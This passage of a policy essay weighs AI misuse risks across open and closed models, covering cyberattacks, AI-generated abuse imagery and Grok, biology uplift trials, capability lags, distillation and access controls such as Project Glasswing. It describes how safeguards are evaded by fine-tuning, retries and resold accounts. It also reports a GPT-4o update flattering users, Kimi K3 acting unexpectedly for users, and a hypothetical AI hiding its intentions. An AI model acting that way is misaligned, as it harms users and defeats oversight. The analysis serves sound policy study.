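The data can't show how common such misuse is. The 832 accounts are a subset of those that Anthropic banned, chosen because staff had enough detail to study them, and hackers who avoided detection are missing. Someone who used AI to write malicious software may also never have broken into anything with it. Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, and Mishcon de Reya points out that skilled attackers may choose open-weight models or other companies' services to avoid this monitoring, so the data probably understates what the most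 capable attackers are doing.

This blind spot makes it hard to compare open and closed models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes further operations, from fraud to surveillance, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The developer of an open-weight model has no user accounts to examine, so misuse of offline models goes unreported partly because nobody is in a position to observe it. A count of published cases would therefore make misuse look common with Claude and very rare with offline models.

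### Sexual images and modified open models

The evidence that open-weight models contributed is much clearer for abusive images. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and gets it removed, studied one dark-web forum for its report *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* (2023). Users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images there in one month. The IWF's analysts selected the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal and judged 2,562 realistic enough for the law to treat them like photographs. Another 416 broke a separate British law on non-photographic images.

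The IWF traced the problem to openly available image models. It found that offenders could legally download everything they needed and then make as many images as they liked offline, where nobody could detect it. Some fine-tuned a model on photographs of a known victim to make new abuse images of the same child, which harms the victim again. Videos followed a few years later. The IWF's analysts found 13 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. These figures count only what analysts found, but better searching alone could hardly explain such an increase.

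For *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt searched Hugging Face and Civitai, two popular websites where users share AI models, for versions of open image models fine-tuned to produce pictures of an identifiable person. They found nearly 35,000, which users had downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022. About 96 per cent of the models depicted women. The subjects ranged from world-famous celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers, and many of the models' descriptions indicated that they were meant for making intimate images.

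The researchers estimate that a small set of photographs and about 15 minutes on a powerful home computer could be enough to make such a model. Most users did not need to make one, because they could download a version that someone else had made. On average, each model had more than 400 downloads.

The study counts downloads, so it measures how available the means of making abusive images were rather than how many women were harmed. Some people never used what they downloaded, others made harmless pictures, and one person with one model could have made thousands of abusive images. The study does answer the question about openness, because every one of these models started as an open-weight model, and users could not have modified them in this way without the weights.

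### Grok

Grok, a closed service, then produced sexual images on an even more visible scale. People on X only had to reply to somebody's photograph and ask the chatbot to undress the person in it. Elon Musk blamed users for the resulting scandal. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that has clashed with Musk before, randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok posted in 11 days around the new year. From this it estimated that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

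The group's definition included people in swimwear or underwear, so many of the 3 million images were probably legal. The group also did not examine the requests, so it could not tell how many of the people shown had consented. Even if only one image in a hundred was abusive, that would be 30,000 in less than two weeks.

The IWF also reported finding sexual images of girls aged about 11 to 13 on a dark web forum, where users said they had made them with Grok. One user had apparently put a Grok image through a different AI tool to make a more extreme one. A person can therefore combine a closed service with other models, and safeguards on only one of them may not prevent the final image.

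The Grok case shows that a closed model is not necessarily safer than an open one. Keeping the weights private protected nobody while the service carried out the requests. In some ways Grok was easier to misuse than an open model, since it needed no download, powerful computer or modified version. It was also part of a social network, so the images appeared publicly, often beneath the victim's post.

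Closed control did make a remedy possible, because X could change Grok for every user at once. In January it first limited image requests to paying users and then announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing. The makers of the open models that Hawkins and colleagues studied could not change copies that people had already downloaded.

AI's contribution is easier to judge for fake images than for cyberattacks. Without AI, a person who could not use an image editor had almost no chance of making a convincing fake in a minute. Grok or a modified open model raised that chance to nearly 100%.

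### Can a chatbot help a novice in a biology laboratory?

AI has no comparable record of harm involving biological weapons. Anthropic's September 2026 report lists biological misuse among the activity the company disrupted, so some people have tried to get prohibited help. But a request to a chatbot doesn't show that the answer would have been enough to cause harm. Researchers have therefore run trials comparing volunteers who may use AI with volunteers who may not.

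Early trials tested planning and found little benefit from AI. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest of the research institute RAND had small teams plan an attack on paper, some with a language model and the internet and others with only the internet. Expert judges found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. In *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), OpenAI gave 100 people written tasks. Average accuracy scores were higher with access to GPT-4, by 0.88 points out of ten for biologists with doctorates and 0.25 for students, but neither difference was statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced it.

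By 2025 written tests were giving different results. In its system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) reported a small trial in which participants with only the internet scored about 25 per cent on a planning task, while those who also had the model scored about 63 per cent. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer. Those with language models were about four times as accurate as those without. Four of the sets also had scores from experts who used only the internet, and novices with AI did better than those experts on three of them.

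None of these people had to make anything work in a laboratory, where tacit knowledge matters too. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help novices with laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic material. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use language models and 76 to a group that had only the internet. They published their analysis plan in advance, and the investigators did not know which group each person was in. These precautions made it harder for their expectations to influence the result.

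| Result | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core series of tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% (53 of 77) | 55.3% (42 of 76) |

The main measure was completion of the core series, which one fewer person achieved in the group with AI than in the other group. The P value was 0.759, so if the models had no effect, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about three times in four.

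The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks. Its largest lead was in growing cells, where the P value was 0.059, just above the usual limit of 0.05 for significance. The researchers also pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times (a hindrance) to 2.62 times. Novices with AI also tended to get further through the steps of a task, even when they didn't finish it.

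### What "no significant difference" can rule out

The trial found "no significant difference", but the models may still have had an effect, because too few people completed the series for the trial to measure small or moderate effects on completion. By a standard statistical calculation, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 10 percentage points to a rise of about 7. A 7-point rise would double the completion rate, from 6.6 to about 14 per cent. If the models had caused such a rise, a trial of this size would have had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting it.

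A doubling would matter if many people were trying to build a weapon. But the trial is strong evidence against a dramatic effect. If the models could have turned most beginners into competent virologists, far more than 4 of the 77 would have finished. High scores on written tests did not carry over to the laboratory. The study by Zhang and colleagues partly explains why, since the models working alone often did better than novices using them. People who know little about a subject may not know what to ask or which answer to trust.

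Conditions also differed from those of a real attack. The volunteers' task was easier because they had a properly equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials in secret. But they had a fixed number of weeks, while a determined attacker could practise for longer, hire help or already have some training. If Shevlane and Dafoe's argument about the "Goldilocks zone" is right, people with partial skills might gain more than complete beginners, and a trial of novices can't test that.

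The trial's largest limitation is that the volunteers used models from mid-2025. By December 2026, people could use much stronger models and had had another year to learn how to work with them. The difference between the early written trials and those of 2025 and 2026 shows how quickly such a result can go out of date. Hong and colleagues present their trial as a measurement of models from one period and call for more tests in real laboratories as the models improve.

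### Why the three records differ

An abusive image is a computer file, so a person with an image model and a photograph has everything needed to make one. This is why the harm came so soon after access. Stable Diffusion, the first widely used open image model, appeared in August 2022, and little more than a year later the IWF was counting thousands of illegal images from one forum.

A cyberattack also needs a target with a weakness, but there are a great many of those on the internet, and an AI agent can reach them without any physical steps. It can also find out within seconds whether an attempt has worked and try something else. Attackers needed both a model and a framework that let it act, and the surge came once the frameworks were freely available too.

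A biological weapon also requires materials, equipment and physical work, which a chatbot cannot supply. It takes days to find out whether a step involving living cells has succeeded, and a beginner may not recognise what went wrong. Each of these obstacles gives other people a chance to notice or prevent the attempt, whatever information the chatbot provides.

Some of these records are also a better guide to the future than others. Abusive images and break-ins are common enough that a rise shows up in the counts within months. Mass attacks with disease are so rare that a few years without one is only weak evidence that the risk hasn't grown. If AI had raised the yearly chance of such an attack tenfold, from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, there would still be a 96 per cent chance of seeing no attack in four years.

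## How fast do dangerous abilities spread, and is there time to prepare?

Hackers did a lot of damage in autumn 2026 with open-weight models that were well behind the best closed ones. The best closed models can carry out longer and harder attacks, so it matters how soon anyone will be able to download something equally good. Researchers measure this lag by finding the closed model that a new open-weight model matches and counting the months between the two releases.

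### The gap in hacking skill

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking. It had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, the easiest suited to a data analyst and the hardest to a security expert with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, a lag of four months. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a lag of nearly seven months. AISI treats the network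 result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't sustain a long plan.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, agreed that GLM-5.2 hacked about as well as Opus 4.6. It judged the model's overall abilities closer to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025. So GLM-5.2 was about four months behind at hacking and six months behind overall.

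It is less clear that the gap is closing. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October) found that the best open model at the time, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the closed models of six to seven months earlier. Barry used different tests, so this doesn't prove that the gap had widened again. But in April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen. AISI had warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat them.

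### The gap in general ability

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier.

Epoch AI's rule favours open models. To account for uncertainty in the scores, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the gap grew to six months. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found an average gap of three months from January 2023 to October 2025, so on this measure the gap has not been shrinking.

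Later estimates are similar. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks models can complete. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates that on 3 December the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

Across 18 benchmarks, open models' average lag behind closed models stayed almost level, at just under five months (Dborin, 2026). The paper's title, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, comes from drawing a straight line through the gaps on one popular index. The line reaches zero on that date, but Dborin didn't believe the forecast.

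These figures also depend on the measurement date. Suppose a new open model matches a closed model released four months earlier, and no better open model comes out for three months. Over those three months, the lag grows from four months to seven.

### Why a benchmark lag can mislead

Open models look better in tests than they are in use, partly because developers can tune them to do well on published questions. *How far behind are open models* compares 9 public benchmarks with 8 private ones, whose questions developers cannot see, and finds a lag of four to six months on the public benchmarks and eight to ten on the private ones. Tests also go out of date. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that each benchmark belongs to a particular era, so no single set can track the gap over the years. They say that despite the excitement over DeepSeek's R1 model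 in January 2025, nobody used it for economically valuable work. They think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 are different, because these models can do many of the coding jobs that people pay Anthropic for.

Weak safeguards on open models make the danger arrive sooner than the benchmarks imply. AISI and CAISI test closed models with the safeguards switched off, whereas a criminal using the public version has to get past them. The open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro hardly refused requests. When DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, AISI simply asked again. So an open model six months behind in ability may already be the most useful model some criminals can get.

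A weaker model can also make up for its failures with more attempts. If a model completes an attack one time in ten, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent, which is nearly as good as a single attempt by a model that succeeds seven times in ten. AISI estimated that one long run on its simulated network cost $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so about 70 DeepSeek runs cost as much as one Opus run. But DeepSeek's model did worse than GLM-5.2, and more attempts don't help with a step that a model can never complete. AISI's simulated networks also have no defenders, whereas repeated failures on a real network might set off an alarm.

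Better software around a model can also shorten the lag. In 2026, hacking frameworks such as ARTEX made older open models more dangerous without changing their weights, an effect that comparing release dates can't measure.

### Deliberate release: Kimi K3

Abilities spread most directly when a developer publishes a model that has them. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) acknowledges that the model trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, although it beat both on a few benchmarks.

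Moonshot had a commercial reason to give away such an expensive model. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* suggests that publishing the weights could spread K3 far beyond Moonshot's own computers and help the company compete with American developers. Moonshot also sells access to its own copy. According to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026), K3 costs $15 per million output tokens (word fragments), compared with $50 for Fable.

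The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published a joint test of K3's hacking ability four days before the weights came out (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). They updated it in August.

| Result | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in the 32-step network attack | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in 10 attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 |
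| Browser flaws, out of 41, turned into a means of running any code | 0 | 20 on average |

K3 was far behind the best American models but ahead of GLM-5.2, which reached step 11 on average. The averages understate the importance of the one complete attack, which shows that anyone with the weights has a model that can sometimes take over a small, poorly defended network by itself, once it has a way in. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

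K3 is too large for a home computer. Its 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). It uses only a small part of them for each fragment of text, but the computer has to keep all of them ready. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the makers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, reports that K3 barely fits on a machine with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips and needs at least 16 of the older B200s. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for serving many customers efficiently.

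Few criminals own such machines, but they can rent them. The cloud company Hyperstack ran K3 on its rental hardware for $64 an hour, or about $1,500 a day. That would put off a casual troublemaker but not a gang that collects large ransoms. Renting does give cloud companies a chance to check their customers, which they would lose if a desktop could run a model with the same abilities.

K3's spread may also cause accidents. Moonshot AI warns that the model can be too proactive and may "make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf", and advises customers to write explicit limits into its instructions. This trait is worrying after the July incident with Claude Mythos 5, especially because nobody can recall K3.

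Z.ai was more cautious with GLM-5.3 in August. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reports the company's own figures, which placed GLM-5.3 behind only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, among the models it tested, at exploiting real software flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai delayed publishing the weights because of this risk, intending the restrictions to be temporary, but released the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash. By October, Epoch AI was counting GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model. A developer can therefore give defenders some time by delaying release, as long as no rival publishes an equally capable model in the meantime.

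### Distillation

Abilities can also spread from a closed model while its weights stay secret. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions, saves its answers, and trains another model to produce similar ones. The second model gains some of the first one's skill without having to develop it from scratch. Because it learns from the first model's answers, it picks up little about subjects on which that model refuses to help.

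Distillation is often legitimate. Thinking Machines, an American company, used Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5 to generate some early training data for its own model, Fortune reports. The disputes are about companies that copy closed models against the owner's wishes. Michael Kratsios, science adviser to the US president, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's technology, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Anthropic has made a similar allegation against operators linked to Alibaba, and Alibaba denies it.

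The Decoder thinks K3's test results lend some support to the accusation against Moonshot. K3 came close to the best American models at general work but fell far behind at hacking, as one would expect if a developer had copied services that block many hacking requests. But the results are weak evidence, because training a model mainly for office work and programming would produce the same pattern.

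If distillation explains much of the open models' progress, how far they lag behind closed models depends partly on how well the closed models' developers can detect and ban accounts that collect answers for training. Safeguards on a closed model would then protect people both by blocking criminals' requests and by leaving fewer dangerous answers for open models to train on.

### Falling costs

Even if nobody copied anything, a given ability would still become cheaper to reproduce. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, explains in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that although the cost of training the world's best model keeps rising, the cost of matching any fixed level of performance falls quickly once somebody has reached it.

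Moonshot says its improvements make K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as Kimi K2, which came out a year earlier. If every year brought the same improvement, an ability that costs $100 million to train into a model today would cost $40 million after one year, $16 million after two and $6.4 million after three, and many more organisations could afford it.

Running a model also gets cheaper. An August 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that models small enough to run on a home graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. If that still holds, a model with K3's test scores could run on a desktop by the summer of 2027, where cloud companies' checks would not apply.

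Toner argues that a government that wants to watch the most advanced systems can concentrate on a few huge data centres, but one that wants to stop people getting help with a particular attack has to control a fixed level of ability and must watch more people every year. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could at first guard a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

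### The adaptation buffer

Toner wrote her essay partly in reply to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had proposed keeping dangerous models away from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, guarding weights against theft, and building safeguards into models. This policy is called nonproliferation, after the effort to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Toner accepts that AI may soon help people carry out terrible attacks and that some people will try. But she opposes trying to keep the technology out of their hands indefinitely, which she thinks would be both oppressive and futile.

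When a capability appears in the best closed models, everyone learns roughly what criminals will be able to do once it spreads. Her alternative is for society to use the time in between, which she calls an adaptation buffer, to build resilience, the ability to withstand an attack and recover from it. For cyberattacks, she suggests helping the operators of power and water systems rework their security, and building the latest models into defensive software before attackers have them. For disease, she suggests screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many viruses.

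Developers and governments can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of a capability for a while, which Toner supports. Researchers can also lengthen it by predicting a capability before it arrives, so that work on defences starts sooner. Toner thought the buffer for one danger had already begun when she wrote, because OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

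The value of extra time depends on how long a defence takes to prepare. The table uses invented figures and assumes that work on the defence starts when a capability first appears at the frontier.

| Defence | Months needed | Months unprotected with a 6-month buffer | Months unprotected with a 9-month buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installing a software fix | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Replacing a hospital's outdated systems | 8 | 2 | 0 |
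| Filtering the air in most public buildings | 60 | 54 | 51 |

A three-month delay makes no difference to the quick defence, saves the hospital, and hardly helps with the air filters. For the slowest defences, the only realistic ways to prepare are to start years before the danger appears or to keep the capability from spreading for years.

The buffer also protects people only from criminals who have to wait for open models, and those who buy resold access to a closed model may not have to. Toner acknowledges other ways the strategy could fail. AI might advance so fast that several new threats arrive together, or somebody might invent a technique that suddenly makes widely available models much better at hacking. The spread of ARTEX in 2026 was a mild example of the second problem.

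### The case for resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued for resilience. The journalist Derek Thompson agreed with them about the economy, where AI's effects have so far been gradual, but not about danger. He thinks AI differs from earlier technologies because it gains abilities that even its developers did not foresee, and that this justifies "extraordinary" regulation, including bans on selling products that are too dangerous.

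Kapoor and Narayanan replied in May 2026 in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They grant that misuse could arrive much faster than economic change, since an attacker does not have to reorganise a company before using a new tool. But they think nonproliferation can gain only a few months, because open models are close behind and adversaries can quickly match the most advanced models. Controls on nuclear weapons work, at great expense, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, and AI has no equivalent bottleneck. A government serious about nonproliferation would have to restrict open-weight models, then paid access to closed ones, and eventually what researchers may publish.

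They also fear that a country relying only on keeping models scarce would have no other protection if a single technical advance made training much cheaper. Resilience spreads defences across many institutions and also helps against attacks that don't involve AI.

Kapoor and Narayanan's best precedent is programs that search software for flaws automatically, for example by feeding it strange inputs until something breaks. These programs have been better at this than any human for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders benefited most, because they used the programs on their own software and could see its inner workings. They admit that the early Internet was less secure, when 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites.

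The precedent has limits. An AI agent can break into a company as well as find flaws, while a program that finds flaws does only the latter. AI also threatens the repair process. In a report from October 2026 listed by Epoch AI, researchers used GLM-5.3 to study security fixes for the Firefox browser that its makers had published but not yet sent to users. The model identified the flaws from the fixes and built working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. Publishing a fix can therefore help attackers until users receive it. Delivering fixes faster is a form of resilience that would solve much of this problem, but defenders have to make that change before attackers exploit the delay.

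Kapoor and Narayanan's other precedent is encryption, which the US government tried to restrict in the 1990s because criminals would use it. The restrictions ended, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. This is a good warning about the harm that controls can do, but encryption is mostly defensive, so its history is weak evidence about a model that helps attackers more than defenders.

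Part of their argument also resembles the claim that AI is just a tool. They object to restricting companies partly because the burden falls on people who are "not directly responsible" for the harm. That objection is fair when somebody misuses a developer's product in a way nobody could have expected, but less so when government testers have just reported that the developer's model will attack a network on request.

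In practice the two sides are closer than their labels suggest. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that some short-term limits can give defenders time, and they regard American controls on chip exports as a modest step. Toner has found that many people who call for nonproliferation really want a delay of a year or two. The two sides still disagree about whether anyone should try to control dangerous abilities permanently.

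### Defences that take years

The most serious objection to relying on resilience is that some defenders can't move quickly. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports Clem Delangue's view that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Delangue runs the model-sharing site Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. A critic named Papadatos answers that hospitals can't change their tactics in a week, as ransomware gangs can.

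Pandemics are even harder to prepare for. The first Covid vaccines reached the public about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was a record, and producing enough for the whole world took much longer. A buffer of four to seven months would have run out before the public got any vaccine. AISI's figure covers only hacking, and the institute warns against applying it to other abilities, so the lag in biology may be different. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models CAISI compared it with.

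Kapoor and Narayanan would answer that governments should make the materials for a biological attack harder to get before turning to vaccines. Governments can already do this by screening DNA orders and tracking dangerous substances. These measures should take less time than a new vaccine and would work whichever model an attacker used. But they have to be in place before a model that could help with an attack exists, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that governments have done little so far. They blame slow legislatures and poor coordination between agencies, which are unlikely to improve within one adaptation buffer. So the case for delaying the release of dangerous abilities is much stronger in biology than in hacking, even for someone who thinks resilience is the right long-term policy.

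### Would a small disaster come first?

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thinks governments will act in time because small disasters will alarm them before large ones happen. He cites the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the Covid pandemic as signs that the public hates paying to prepare for a threat but is eager to react, or overreact, once it has struck. He thinks campaigners who demand a ban on open-weight models today would use up their influence and lose, but that governments would need little persuasion to ban the models after AI-assisted hackers had done billions of dollars of damage.

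Alexander concludes that people should press for action in advance only when the first shock would come too late. He includes a takeover by superintelligent AI, because a clever adversary would hide its intentions until it was sure of winning. He excludes hacking and, with less confidence, biological terrorism.

The autumn of 2026 was an early test of his prediction about hacking. The FBI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the surge with alerts and advice, far from the panic he expects. But the attacks had mostly used familiar weaknesses and may not have been bad enough to cause panic. He doesn't say how large a disaster has to be, which makes his theory hard to refute and risky to rely on.

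Alexander himself says the strongest counterargument is that nobody may attempt a biological attack in the short interval before AI makes such attacks enormously more deadly. If attempts happen at random, at an average rate of *r* a year, and the interval lasts *t* years, the chance that nobody tries is e^(−*rt*), where e is about 2.718.

| Attempts per year | Chance of no attempt in 2 years | Chance of no attempt in 6 months |
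|---|---|---|
| One every two years | 37% | 78% |
| Four | 0.03% | 14% |

If attempts are rare and progress is fast, the warning will probably never come. Alexander expects AI to make attacks more frequent too, which would move the world from the table's upper row towards its lower one. That is plausible, but an attempt serves as a warning only if investigators notice it and discover that AI helped, which is hard when the attacker used an open model offline.

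A ban would also work only where a government could enforce it. An American or British law would not bind Moonshot or Z.ai in China. Air filters and protective equipment do not depend on controlling foreign developers, and governments can start on them without settling the argument about open weights. If governments wait for a first disaster before starting on these defences too, the slowest will not be ready until years later.

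## Does restricting access to a model work?

A developer that keeps its model's weights private can choose who uses the model and for what, which can provide some of the time that slow defences need. It can also change these restrictions after release, which the publisher of an open-weight model cannot do. But its checks have to stop attackers without blocking defenders who need the same abilities, and none of them apply to a thief who copies the weights.

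### What the owner of a closed model can do

A model's owner can vet users before giving them access to its more dangerous abilities. Vetting helps in computer security because a defender and an attacker may type the same request, such as asking where a program's flaws are. In May 2026 OpenAI offered its model GPT-5.5 at three levels of access, according to ice-ice-bear (2026). The public got the standard safeguards, and security staff who had proved their identity got fewer refusals. The most permissive version was for people authorized to attack a system as a test.

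The owner also trains the model to refuse harmful requests and adds classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous-looking requests and answers. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes classifiers that check an answer as the model writes it. If they flag a possible violation, the system can pause while a larger model reviews the conversation to determine whether to withhold the answer.

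Classifiers sometimes miss harmful requests and sometimes block innocent ones. Making them stricter means they miss fewer harmful requests but block more innocent ones. As an invented example, suppose a company receives a million requests a day and 100 of them are harmful.

| Classifier | Harmful requests missed | Innocent requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient (catches 90% of harmful requests, blocks 0.1% of innocent ones) | 10 | about 1,000 |
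| Strict (catches 99% of harmful requests, blocks 1% of innocent ones) | 1 | about 10,000 |

The strict classifier stops nine more harmful requests and blocks about 9,000 more innocent ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses the term "safety margin" for the probably innocent requests that a classifier blocks anyway. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier model. When Fable 5's classifier blocks a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Because of the margin, someone who gets slightly past the classifier usually reaches only material that was unlikely to do harm.

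Some misuse shows up only across many conversations, so companies also review accounts and ban people. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to help find and stop misuse, and admits that this policy hurts the company with customers.

Bans also limit how many times a person can try to get past a company's safeguards. Suppose each harmful request has a one in a thousand chance of getting past all of them, independently of the others. A user who can try 1,000 times has a 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63 per cent, chance of succeeding at least once. If the company bans the account after 20 attempts, the chance falls to 1 − 0.999^20, or about 2 per cent. But a criminal who buys 50 accounts from a reseller can again make 1,000 attempts. The trade in resold access, which supplied some of the attackers in autumn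 2026, therefore weakens the other safeguards as well as the vetting.

Finally, an owner can repair or withdraw a model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in April 2025. Outsiders found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version.

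### What remains once the weights are public

| Measure | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | The owner decides who gets an account | Anyone can download the model, though cloud companies can check people who rent computers to run it |
| Trained refusals | Some users get round them | Users can also remove them by fine-tuning |
| Classifiers | The owner runs them on its own servers | The developer can supply them, but users can switch them off |
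| Monitoring and bans | The owner sees how people use the model | Nobody sees what people do on their own computers |
| Repairs | The owner changes the model for everyone at once | Users can keep the old version |
| Withdrawal | The owner can end access within hours | Copies keep working |

Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. They write that a user can undo the safeguards of any model with enough fine-tuning on enough data. At best, a developer can make this slow and expensive.

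Nobody can reverse the release of a model's weights, because every copy is complete and works without any connection to the developer. Casper and colleagues contrast the GPT-4o update with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. If testers had found a similar fault in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could have published a better version but could not have made anybody use it. Websites can stop hosting a model, which deters casual users, but determined ones copy it elsewhere, as they did with the hacking framework ARTEX after GitHub removed it.

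Publishing a model's weights also makes it harder to work out who is responsible for a harm, since several people in different countries may have modified the model before someone misused it. But outsiders can examine an open-weight model in ways that the owner of a closed one may not allow. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers do safety research on a model close to the frontier.

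### Project Glasswing

Anthropic made the most ambitious attempt to help defenders by restricting access to a model. On 7 April 2026 it announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that it did not plan to release the model to the public. Through *Project Glasswing* (2026), it instead gave access to partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software.

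These organisations' products run on a huge number of other people's computers, so when one of them fixes a flaw, it protects millions of users. Anthropic also expected other developers to have models with similar abilities soon, and in June it estimated that this would take 6 to 12 months. Glasswing was therefore an attempt to use what Helen Toner calls an adaptation buffer, by giving defenders the model before attackers could get anything like it.

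Mythos Preview soon found serious flaws that people and older programs had missed. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, allowed an attacker to crash any machine running it. Another was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video. Automated tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the problem. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that the makers of the Firefox browser used the model to find and fix 271 flaws.

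By June the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would join, from more than 15 countries and industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

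A flaw stays dangerous until somebody fixes it and users install the fix. When Anthropic first published technical details, software makers had fully fixed fewer than 1 per cent of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found, according to Mostly Serious. By June, Anthropic considered checking, reporting and fixing flaws to be the bottleneck in computer security. Many partners were also using the model to write fixes. Until they finish, attackers have a reason to steal the long list of unfixed flaws.

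Glasswing helped defenders. Mosk found that firms with early access disclosed far more flaws. The project could do much less about the wave of attacks that autumn, because it looked for unknown flaws and the attackers mostly used known ones. It also didn't reach most defenders. Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the best available tools, but by June it had admitted about 200 organisations to the project.

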